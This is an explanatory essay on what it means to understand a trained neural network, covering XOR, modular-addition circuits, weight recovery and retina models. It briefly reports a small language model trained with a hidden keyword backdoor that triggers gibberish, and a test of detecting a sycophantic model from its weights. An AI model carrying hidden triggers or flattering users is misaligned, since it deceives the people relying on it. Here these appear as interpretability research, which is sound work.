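# What it would mean to understand how a trained neural network computes, and which measurements would be enough

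## What is being asked, and why does full access to a network not answer it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple elements, joined by adjustable numbers that set how strongly one element affects another. Such networks recognise faces, translate between languages, play Go and produce chatbot replies. Nobody writes down the rules for how they do this. A programmer specifies the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are right often enough.

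Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every number in it and run it as often as they like, yet the people who build these networks mostly cannot explain how a given one arrives at its answers. Given this situation, Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, asked what would count as understanding such a network and what is the smallest set of measurements that would let us understand it.

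### A network small enough to read

The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* in Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* works through a network that a reader can check by hand. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron, which takes in several numbers and puts out one. Units sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The XOR network has one hidden layer (hidden because it lies between input and output) with two units in it. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias, which one can treat as one more weight. Then it applies a fixed function to the total. The usual choice is the rectified linear function,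 ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. With inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden units h₁ and h₂, and output y, the whole network is:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

All four weights into the hidden layer equal 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the weights into the output are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. That makes nine numbers. The number a unit puts out for a particular input is its activation, and working through the layers from input to output is a forward pass. Four forward passes cover every case:

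| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network needs the ReLU to compute XOR. Without it, each layer would only add up multiples of its inputs, so the two layers would be equivalent to one. Such a network would minimize its squared error on XOR by outputting 0.5 for every input.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose these nine numbers by hand, whereas training finds them by search. It starts from small random weights, runs the network on examples and measures the error, for instance the average squared difference between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent then computes which direction to change each weight to lower the error, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats. The examples supply a target for the output but none for the hidden units, so training may use those units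 in any way that lowers the error. Trained networks are hard to understand mainly because no person decided what each hidden unit is for.

The result of the search also depends on its random starting point, called the seed, so different seeds give different trained networks. A network with hidden units max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), whose output is their sum, also solves XOR, but it compares the inputs instead of counting them as the textbook's network does. According to the textbook, gradient descent would in practice usually miss such clean whole-number solutions and find one that is much harder to read.

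### What one can record

A measurement, in the broad sense needed here, is anything one can record about a network. There are five kinds.

1. Outputs. For the XOR network these are 0, 1, 1, 0. Together they describe its behaviour, the mapping from inputs to outputs, without regard to what happens inside.
2. Activations, such as the two middle columns of the table.
3. Weights: the nine numbers, along with the layout that says what connects to what.
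4. Responses to interventions. An intervention changes an internal quantity on purpose. Hold h₂ at 0, and the output for the input (1, 1) jumps from 0 to 2 while the other three outputs stay as they were.
5. Training history: the seed, the examples and their order, and the weights at each step along the way.

These kinds overlap. Anyone who has the weights and the layout can compute the outputs, the activations and the effect of any intervention for any input. But they generally cannot recover the training history from the final weights.

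In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah compared studying the insides of artificial networks, as he does, with studying brains. A neuroscientist makes noisy recordings of a limited number of neurons and loses access to them when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Olah can record how every unit responds to millions of images and return to the same units the next day. Even a complete map of a brain's wiring would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, while an artificial network's weights are all available. Researchers at different institutions can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know one unit of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a car detector. He thought that the weights give researchers, in principle, everything they need to reason through a network, and that with effort one can read algorithms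 directly off the weights.

### The thought experiment of 2015

Gao and Ganguli were writing for neuroscientists, whose experiments at the time typically recorded hundreds of neurons out of circuits with millions or more. To examine the natural hope that more data would bring understanding, they supposed that neuroscientists could measure an entire circuit's connections, its activity and its changes through learning while an animal behaved. They then asked how anyone would extract understanding from such a record, and whether only part of it could have led to the same understanding.

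They pointed out that artificial networks already put us in that position. We know every connection, the activity of every unit, the rule that changed the weights and the network's whole "developmental experience", meaning every example used in training. We can also carry out virtually any experiment on it. Yet we still don't understand the network, and we have no agreed standard for deciding when we do. Their first question, based on a suggestion by the physicist Richard Feynman, proposes a benchmark by asking whether we can say something about what a network does without simulating it in detail. Their second question is whether we could arrive at such statements without measuring every detail and, if so, what the minimal set of measurements would be. The benchmark has to come first because nobody can say whether a set of measurements is enough until someone has said what the measurements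 are to explain, and how accurately.

They meant the exercise to sharpen the questions, and did not expect the answers to carry over directly to brains, which they thought were far more complex. Theorists already had some general results, such as how the complexity of the functions a network can compute grows with its number of layers. But these results do not explain how a particular trained network tells a cat from a dog.

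Four years later, little had changed. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand those lines in a course. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording could inspect any of them, but reported that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how the processing worked.

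Even well-equipped groups have since made this goal less of a priority. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on making advanced AI go well. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. Lindsey gives the urgency of present safety work as a main reason, so the change of course is weak evidence that the old aim is unreachable, and better evidence that the teams' full access to their own models had not yet been enough to reach it.

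### Having, running and grasping

Having a complete description of a network, being able to run it, and understanding how it works are three different things that are easy to confuse. In the XOR network, the description is the nine numbers, and running it means doing the arithmetic. Understanding it means knowing, roughly, that h₁ counts how many inputs are on, h₂ is above zero only when both are on, and the output subtracts twice h₂ from h₁, which gives zero when both inputs are on.

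Someone who understands this much can predict what the network will do in cases nobody has tested. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs, rising until the sum reaches 1 and falling after that, so the inputs (0.5, 0.5) must give 1 and the inputs (3, 0) must give −1. Without h₂, the network would just add its inputs. Getting from a description of the network to this understanding takes only a minute when there are nine numbers, so the difference between the two is easy to overlook. Nobody knows how to do it in general for a network with nine million.

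Being able to run a network may not be enough to understand it. Gao and Ganguli imagine a model of a brain circuit that includes even the ion channels and synaptic vesicles (packets of chemical transmitter) in each neuron, and suppose that it predicts behaviour correctly. If simulating this model were the *only* way to predict the behaviour, they write, we would be reluctant to say that we understood how the behaviour comes about. The simulation produces one answer at a time, without showing which details matter and which could be dropped without loss. They considered telling these apart to be much of what understanding is.

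The point is harder to avoid for artificial networks, because a perfect simulation of a network is just another copy of it. If having one were enough for understanding, copying a file would be too. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise. When a network f maps an input x to an output y, the trace of the forward pass, a list of every intermediate result, explains the output in a trivial sense and is even a formal proof that f(x) = y. For the XOR network and the input (1, 1), the trace records that the sum is 2, so h₁ is 2, that subtracting 1 gives h₂ = 1, and that the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. This proof is complete, and one exists for every input to every network. Yet such explanations are typically poor because they are neither concise nor illuminating. The trace for (1, 1) does not even establish the output for (0, 1).

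A simulator is useful only to someone who knows what to try, even if it can perfectly answer any what-if question, including questions about interventions. In one experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Alan Turing Institute trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. A person could run that model for years without typing the keyword or noticing anything wrong, while someone who understood how the model worked would know about the keyword without having typed it. There is still some merit in the objection that a perfect simulator is enough, and that wanting more could be just a human fondness for short explanations. Gao and Ganguli object only to simulation as the sole means of prediction.

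### Giving a reader every weight

The gap between having a description and understanding it used to be easy to excuse, because no one can read thousands of raw numbers and hold them in mind. Large language models can at least take them all in, and in November 2026 several groups tried something close to the thought experiment. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, with no tools and no way to run it, and asked which game the network had learned to play. Astra correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence.

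Goworek and colleagues repeated the test on four game networks, and Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts. When they shuffled the weights, its answers fell to chance, so its success came from the weights. They then trained networks on three games that were not in the original test. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time, such as the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game, but it mostly missed how the games worked. It inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to whack them.

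The first layer accounts for much of this pattern. In these networks, each first-layer weight corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, and the prompt listed the kinds. If an object never appears on a square, gradient descent gets no signal for changing the weights for that object and square, so they stay near their small starting values. The first-layer weights therefore show where objects appeared in training, and a person can see this in a simple heatmap. The later layers determine what the network does with the positions.

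The result was different for a network that Astra had itself written to play Breakout, weight by weight and without training. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated it back into an ordinary program, and Goworek and colleagues found that both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states they tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four compute where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The comparison with the trained networks is not quite fair, because here the two models could analyse the weights with code, though they could not run the network. Still, complete access was enough for this network, whose weights followed a readable plan, which suggests that the quantity of numbers is only part of the obstacle.

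Lillicrap and Kording had proposed a similar test. They argued that if we had a useful language for describing how networks work, we could use it to construct a powerful network directly, without training. Something like this has now happened for Breakout, but not for handwritten digits. The networks Astra wrote for digits classified about 50% of test images correctly, while a crude method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit got 82%, and a trained network of the same layout got 97%.

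Size and familiarity also matter. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The model did accurate arithmetic on individual layers and worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation from input to output. When he reordered the output labels in a network trained on a well-known set of photographs, Claude still separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs, but it was wrong about every pair of classes it then interpreted, apparently because it relied on its memory of the usual order. Most of these tests were single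 runs on one model.

Ahmed also cites Takehi and colleagues, who found that Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its user). It could tell once it inspected their attention patterns, which are activations that show which earlier words a model draws on at each point. Anyone with the weights can compute those patterns for any text, so the information was in principle already available from the weights, even though Astra could not find it there.

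## Why is reproducing a network's behaviour not enough?

Building something that gives the same outputs as a network may not show how the network works, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. The two XOR networks discussed earlier give the same outputs, but one counts the inputs that are on and the other compares them. However, a person chose their weights, so they do not show that training produces such differences. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the distance between what models do and what we know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". Some of the closest studies of that gap concern networks that do the arithmetic of a clock face.

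### Adding round a circle

Addition modulo a number p keeps only the remainder after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, and 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) to add modulo the prime number 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right.

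Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to do so with trigonometry, in four steps.

1. The network replaces each input number with a list of learned numbers, its embedding. The embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far round the circle one moves in going from one number to the next.
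2. The middle layers combine the two points into the point for the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last layer gives every candidate answer c a score, or logit, of cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up such scores for several frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

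The fourth step is needed because a single frequency separates the candidates poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score about 0.998. Waves of different frequencies all peak at the right answer but have their other high points in different places, so the right answer has a clearly higher total than the other candidates. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

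Of the 512 units in the hidden layer, 433 closely followed a formula in sines and cosines of one frequency, and the predicted scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the real ones. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the error rose considerably, but deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared two in detail. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed attention, the component that sets how much of each input to pass on, at a constant value, so the network could only add the two embeddings before its hidden layer. Both networks learned the task, and both placed the numbers on circles.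 According to Zhong and colleagues, the second network computed the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle, and determined which slice of the disc contained it, rather than adding angles. They called this procedure the Pizza.

The sum 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock shows the difference. If 0 is at 0° and each number is 30° further round than the one before, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

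- **Clock.** Add the angles: 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. The number at 30° is 1.
- **Pizza.** The two points have coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction 15°, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. Double the 15° to get 30°, and the answer is again 1.

The doubling is necessary because the midpoint lies either at half the sum of the angles or in the opposite direction. The sum 6 + 7 also equals 1, and its midpoint is at 195°, which doubles to 390° and so to 30°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. A network can do the doubling without multiplying anything, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

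The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also the centre, although the three sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is 59, but many pairs come close. The network uses several circles with different frequencies, which helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got all of them right.

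Zhong and colleagues had two main ways of telling the algorithms apart. The first uses the scores. For a single circle they are:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza formula has an extra factor, the distance from the centre to the midpoint between the inputs. This distance is 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 0 + 1, so the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. The network with fixed attention showed this dependence, but the ordinary one did not. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

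The second test slightly changes the embedding of a, records how the score moves, and then does the same for b. If a network begins by adding the two embeddings, the two effects must be the same. If it multiplies them, the effects generally differ. The network with fixed attention got 99% and the ordinary one 33% on a measure where 100% means that the effects point in the same direction.

The first test compares only outputs. The two networks choose the same answers but give different scores, so whether they behave the same depends on whether "behaviour" means the answers or the scores. Networks can also learn the task in other ways. Only 34% of all the one-layer transformers that learned it arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

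### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that any number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a short list, and only one number is on both lists. In the networks, the units of one frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates in a similar but less exact way, and several frequencies together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed should grow only with the logarithm of p, and they found such growth in both kinds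 of transformer and in simpler networks. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to a standard search algorithm that two programmers implement with different data structures.

An overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the total input to each hidden unit before the ReLU. In the supposed Clock network, these totals formed the same disc as in the Pizza network. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that the units of both kinds of transformer respond most strongly to nearly the same pairs of inputs.

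Their own figures leave some room for doubt. The two kinds of transformer differ by a statistically significant amount on every measure in the appendix, which describes the difference on Zhong and colleagues' symmetry test as very strong. Despite the dispute, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still presented the Clock as the established account of these transformers.

One of the four designs joins the two embeddings end to end, where the others add or mix them. Like the others, it can add, but its totals form a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened doughnut, and so as a member of the same family. Networks can also differ in finer detail. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks that learned addition modulo 31 and reports that a change in the learning rule made them depend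 on more frequencies. Even with the rule unchanged, the hidden activations of networks from different seeds had a similarity of only 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. So "the same mechanism" can mean the same template, the same geometry or the same frequencies, and whoever is right in the dispute, a list of correct sums does not show whether two networks share any of these. Having the weights did not settle the dispute by itself either, because both sides had all of them.

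### One picture, two networks

The internal differences between networks that do modular addition are so subtle that experts disagree about whether they exist. Such differences are much clearer in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), where each network generates a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Each hidden unit's activations across all the pixels also form an image, so one can see how the network builds the picture unit by unit.

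The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the software made the next generation by randomly altering the parents' networks, sometimes adding units. Over many generations, users arrived at a picture of a skull, though nobody had set that as a goal. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

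The two networks are very different internally. The bred network has left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show a patchwork of patterns, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one fact, such as the shape of both halves, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

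Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, but the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and nearly always broke its symmetry. They chose which examples to print, but also published the results for all the weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

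One objection is that the trained network might be orderly if we looked at the right combinations of units instead of one unit at a time. This has happened with networks that multiply modulo a prime. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the same few clean frequencies appear in these networks as in networks that add, once each number is relabelled by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Multiplying numbers then becomes adding labels. Under the original labels, the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition.

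Kumar and colleagues anticipated the objection that their result depends on which combinations of units one looks at. They examined the activations along other axes, and they also moved all the weights together in random directions, a test that does not depend on that choice. The bred skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained one still lost its structure. This answers the objection well, at least for the perturbations.

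A doubt that is harder to remove is that breeding favoured the property that the weight test measures, while nothing in the copy's training did. Picbreeder's users always chose among randomly altered networks, so a network was more likely to have descendants if its alterations gave sensible pictures. The comparison also covers only three pictures and very small networks, so it is weak evidence about how large models are organised inside. But it does show that identical outputs can come from very different internals, even when the layout is the same.

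### When the outputs give away the weights

However, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that one can work out the layout and weights of many ReLU networks using only chosen inputs and the resulting outputs.

The method relies on the bend in the ReLU function. While no unit switches between silent and active, the output follows a straight line, and when a unit switches, the slope usually changes. In the XOR network that counts its inputs, with x₂ held at 0, the output stays at 0 as x₁ increases from below zero to 0, rises with slope 1 until x₁ = 1, and then falls with slope −1. The two bends indicate two hidden units. The slope changes by +1 at the first bend and by −2 at the second, which are the products of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. With x₂ at 0.5, the bends move to −0.5 and 0.5. The bends therefore lie on the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0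 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which shows that both inputs have equal weight and reveals the biases.

In a deeper network, the switching boundary of a first-layer unit is straight across the whole input space. The boundary of a later unit bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, and the weight between the two units can be calculated from the size of the bend. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm searches along random lines for points where the slope changes, fits a flat boundary around each one, and checks whether that boundary is still there far away. If it is, the unit belongs to the first layer. The algorithm then follows the bent boundaries to find the next layer, and repeats this for each later layer.

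Two ambiguities always remain, because the output stays the same if one reorders a layer's units along with their weights, or multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. The proof also excludes some networks, such as those in which the boundaries of two connected units never cross. For instance, if one unit always outputs zero when the next is active, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output, so no query can reveal the weight's exact value. In experiments, the algorithm accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. It needs exact outputs and fails if they are noisy.

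This does not contradict the earlier examples, because Rolnick and Körding observe much more of the network's behaviour. They can query any point in a continuous input space and read the exact output. The two XOR networks agree on the task's four inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. The networks that add modulo 59 have only 3,481 possible inputs, with nothing between them to query.

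If the recovery succeeds completely, the investigator has every weight, which is where Gao and Ganguli's thought experiment began. Nanda and colleagues had every weight of their network from the start and still had to discover the circles.

Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an old one, tells us even less about how the old one works. Kumar and colleagues used it to train a second network to draw the same picture of a skull as the first. The two networks had the same layout and produced the same picture, but their internal organisation differed. A distilled network need not share the original's mechanism, and if it did, it would be just as hard to read. Distillation could help if the copy were something a person can follow, such as a short program, but one would still have to check that the program reaches its answers in the same way as the network.

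### What behaviour can settle

Behaviour is still a reasonable place to start. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms is misleading, because a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and we find out what needs explaining by observing behaviour. Behaviour also limits which explanations are possible. Unusual cases and patterns of mistakes are especially useful for this, because particular algorithms produce recognisable behaviour there.

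Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network gave correct answers for pairs it had never seen, so it could not have been relying only on a memorised list of sums. A Pizza with a single circle cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, so a network that gets both right must be using a different method or an additional one.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for such a signature in a large model. They found that the accuracy of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at adding up a list of things depended on what the things were, which suggests that it had no single procedure for addition. They warn that such signatures become harder to find as models improve, since a model could get every sum right and still use a separate mechanism for each kind of object.

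## What could "understanding a network" mean?

People who study networks and brains have proposed several standards for understanding how a network works, which takes more than a complete list of its weights or a perfect copy of its behaviour. A person might have to predict what the network does without running it, find a simpler model of it, describe it briefly, identify its parts and what each one does, or be able to build and change it at will. Many researchers hold more than one of these standards, but a person can meet some and fail others.

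### Predicting without calculating

Gao and Ganguli took their benchmark from Feynman, who credited the idea to another physicist, Paul Dirac. In a passage reprinted in *Paul Dirac* (2015), Feynman reports that Dirac said he understood an equation if he could figure out "the characteristics of its solution without actually solving it". Feynman added that this kind of understanding is inexact and unmathematical, but that physicists need it.

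Suppose that x is the size of a population, as a fraction of what its habitat can support, and that it grows at the rate x(1 − x). We can tell how the population will change without using calculus to solve this equation. The rate is zero when x is 0 or 1, positive in between and negative above 1, so a small population must grow until it levels off near 1, and one that is too large must shrink back towards 1. Gao and Ganguli give the example of fluid mechanics, where physicists can say many things about particular flows without solving the full equations numerically each time.

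The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks gave the idea a general form in 2005. They hold that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) points out that Gao and Ganguli rely on the same criterion. De Regt and Dieks contrast an intelligible theory with an oracle, a black box that predicts every observation perfectly. An oracle would not count as a scientific theory because nobody could grasp how it arrives at its predictions. A network that people can run but not explain is much like an oracle. Intelligibility on this view also depends on the scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a network that is opaque to one generation may be intelligible to the next.

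*Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* raises the objection that physicists would already understand quantum mechanics by this criterion, although Feynman thought that nobody does. De Regt's distinction between understanding a theory and understanding a phenomenon, which Thompson (2021) recommends to neuroscientists in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, partly answers this objection. Understanding a theory means being able to use it, while understanding a phenomenon requires an adequate explanation of it. Physicists can use quantum mechanics even while they disagree about what it implies about the world.

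A more practical problem for networks is that someone who knows only that a network computes XOR can predict its four outputs without running it or knowing anything about its insides. The predictions therefore have to go beyond what the task implies, such as the output for (0.5, 0.5), where the counting and comparing networks differ. Gao and Ganguli also ask only whether we can say "something" about a network, without specifying how much or how accurately. Other researchers have since turned the idea into a numerical test.

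### A simpler model

Gao and Ganguli also wanted coarse-grained models, which drop detail and still predict the behaviour of interest. Ideally these models would form a hierarchy, each predicting behaviour at a different level of resolution. Comparing the levels would show which details matter.

Ganguli later helped try this on an artificial network. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) started from a three-layer network that predicts the firing of salamander ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. The network was trained only on natural scenes, but it also reproduced the cells' responses to several artificial stimuli. In one of these, the omitted stimulus response, a regular series of flashes stops and the cell fires a large burst, timed to when the next flash was due. Predicting the burst accurately did not explain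 why it occurs or how the cell "remembers" the rhythm.

Tanaka and colleagues reduced the network in three steps.

1. They divided the output among the units of the first layer. To do this, they imagined turning the stimulus up gradually from a blank screen to full strength, and averaged how sensitive the output was to each unit along the way. This average is the unit's effective weight. Multiplying it by the input that the unit receives from the stimulus gives the unit's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.
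2. They combined units that a stimulus affects equally. The first layer has eight types of unit, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions, which makes 10,368 contributions. A flash that fills the screen has the same effect at every position, so only eight contributions remain. A moving bar looks the same all along its length, which leaves 8 × 36 = 288.
3. They kept only the units with large contributions and connected them directly to the output, using the effective weights.

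The first step also works on the network that computes XOR by counting, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and output h₁ − 2h₂. As both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, h₁ is active throughout, so its effective weight is 1. But h₂ becomes active only at the halfway point, so its effective weight is half of −2, or −1. The inputs add 2 to each unit's total, so the units contribute 2 and −2, which sum to the correct output, 0. For the input (0, 1), h₂ never becomes active, so its effective weight is 0. The effective weights depend on the stimulus, and computing them requires the full network.

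In the retina network, three of the eight types were enough to produce the omitted stimulus response. One is an OFF type, which makes the cell fire when the light dims, and it accounts for the small responses to the flashes themselves. The other two are ON types, which make the cell fire when the light brightens, and they produce the burst. One responds early and adds up several past flashes, so it contributes more when the flashes come quickly. The other responds late and only to the last flash. The balance between the two changes with the rhythm of the flashes, which shifts the peak of the burst. In an earlier model with one ON and one OFF pathway, the start of the burst shifted with the rhythm but the peak did not.

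The same three types also accounted for three other responses. For example, a stronger stimulus makes the cell respond sooner. In the reduced model, fast excitation starts the response and slower inhibition cuts it off. The inhibition grows with the strength of the stimulus, so the response peaks earlier. These explanations agreed with theories that physiologists had already developed. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a less demanding test than a new experiment.

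Later results were mixed. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, compared such a network's units with recordings from cells inside other retinas. The best matches between units and cells were about as close as the best matches among the cells themselves. This team, which overlaps with the earlier one, also built a separate model with only three pathways, and it reproduced the key features of the omitted stimulus response. Such a model does not need weights from the full network. However, it had two OFF types and one ON type instead of one OFF and two ON. Some of the difference may be due to labelling. Tanaka and colleagues classified a type by its net effect on the output, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues, at least in analysing another response, classified it by how the unit itself reacts to light.

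An experiment on mice raises a more serious doubt. In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) found that in healthy retinas the delay between the last flash and the burst grows with the interval between flashes, with a slope of 1.13, where 1 would be perfect timing. When they used a drug to block one kind of inhibition, the burst remained but the slope fell to 0.07. They concluded that inhibition sets the timing, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which two excitatory ON cells set it. They suspect that the network's units mix the properties of several kinds of cell, though they acknowledge that salamanders may differ from mice. Even if a reduced model is wrong about the animal, it can still be right about the network, which is all that matters for understanding the network.

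Lillicrap and Kording doubt that coarse-graining can succeed with brains or with networks that do complicated tasks. Its supporters often cite gases, which can be described by temperature and pressure without tracking the position of each atom. But the atoms of a gas are all alike and soon lose the effects of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of learning. The retina network fits this argument fairly well. Tanaka and colleagues could reduce 10,368 contributions to eight because the units of each type are copies of each other and the flashes affect them all in the same way. They suggest using statistical methods to find simpler descriptions where there is no such symmetry, but leave this to future work.

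### A short description

Lillicrap and Kording think a description must be compact for people to understand a system through it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options for each, and nobody knows a comparably short way to judge its positions. People have long tried to distil good play into books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the rules for good play have a heavy tail, so a player who learned the most important ones would still miss much of what matters.

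They expect the same of networks that deal with the everyday world, because many facts about it cannot be derived from other facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song mentions red ones. A system that handles thousands of kinds of object must store many such facts. When researchers tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not interpret the smaller networks either.

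The number of possible games is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a few rules can cover a great many cases, as they do in tic-tac-toe. The rules of addition cover infinitely many sums. It is better evidence that people tried for so long to write down how to play Go well and failed, though they may not have found the right concepts.

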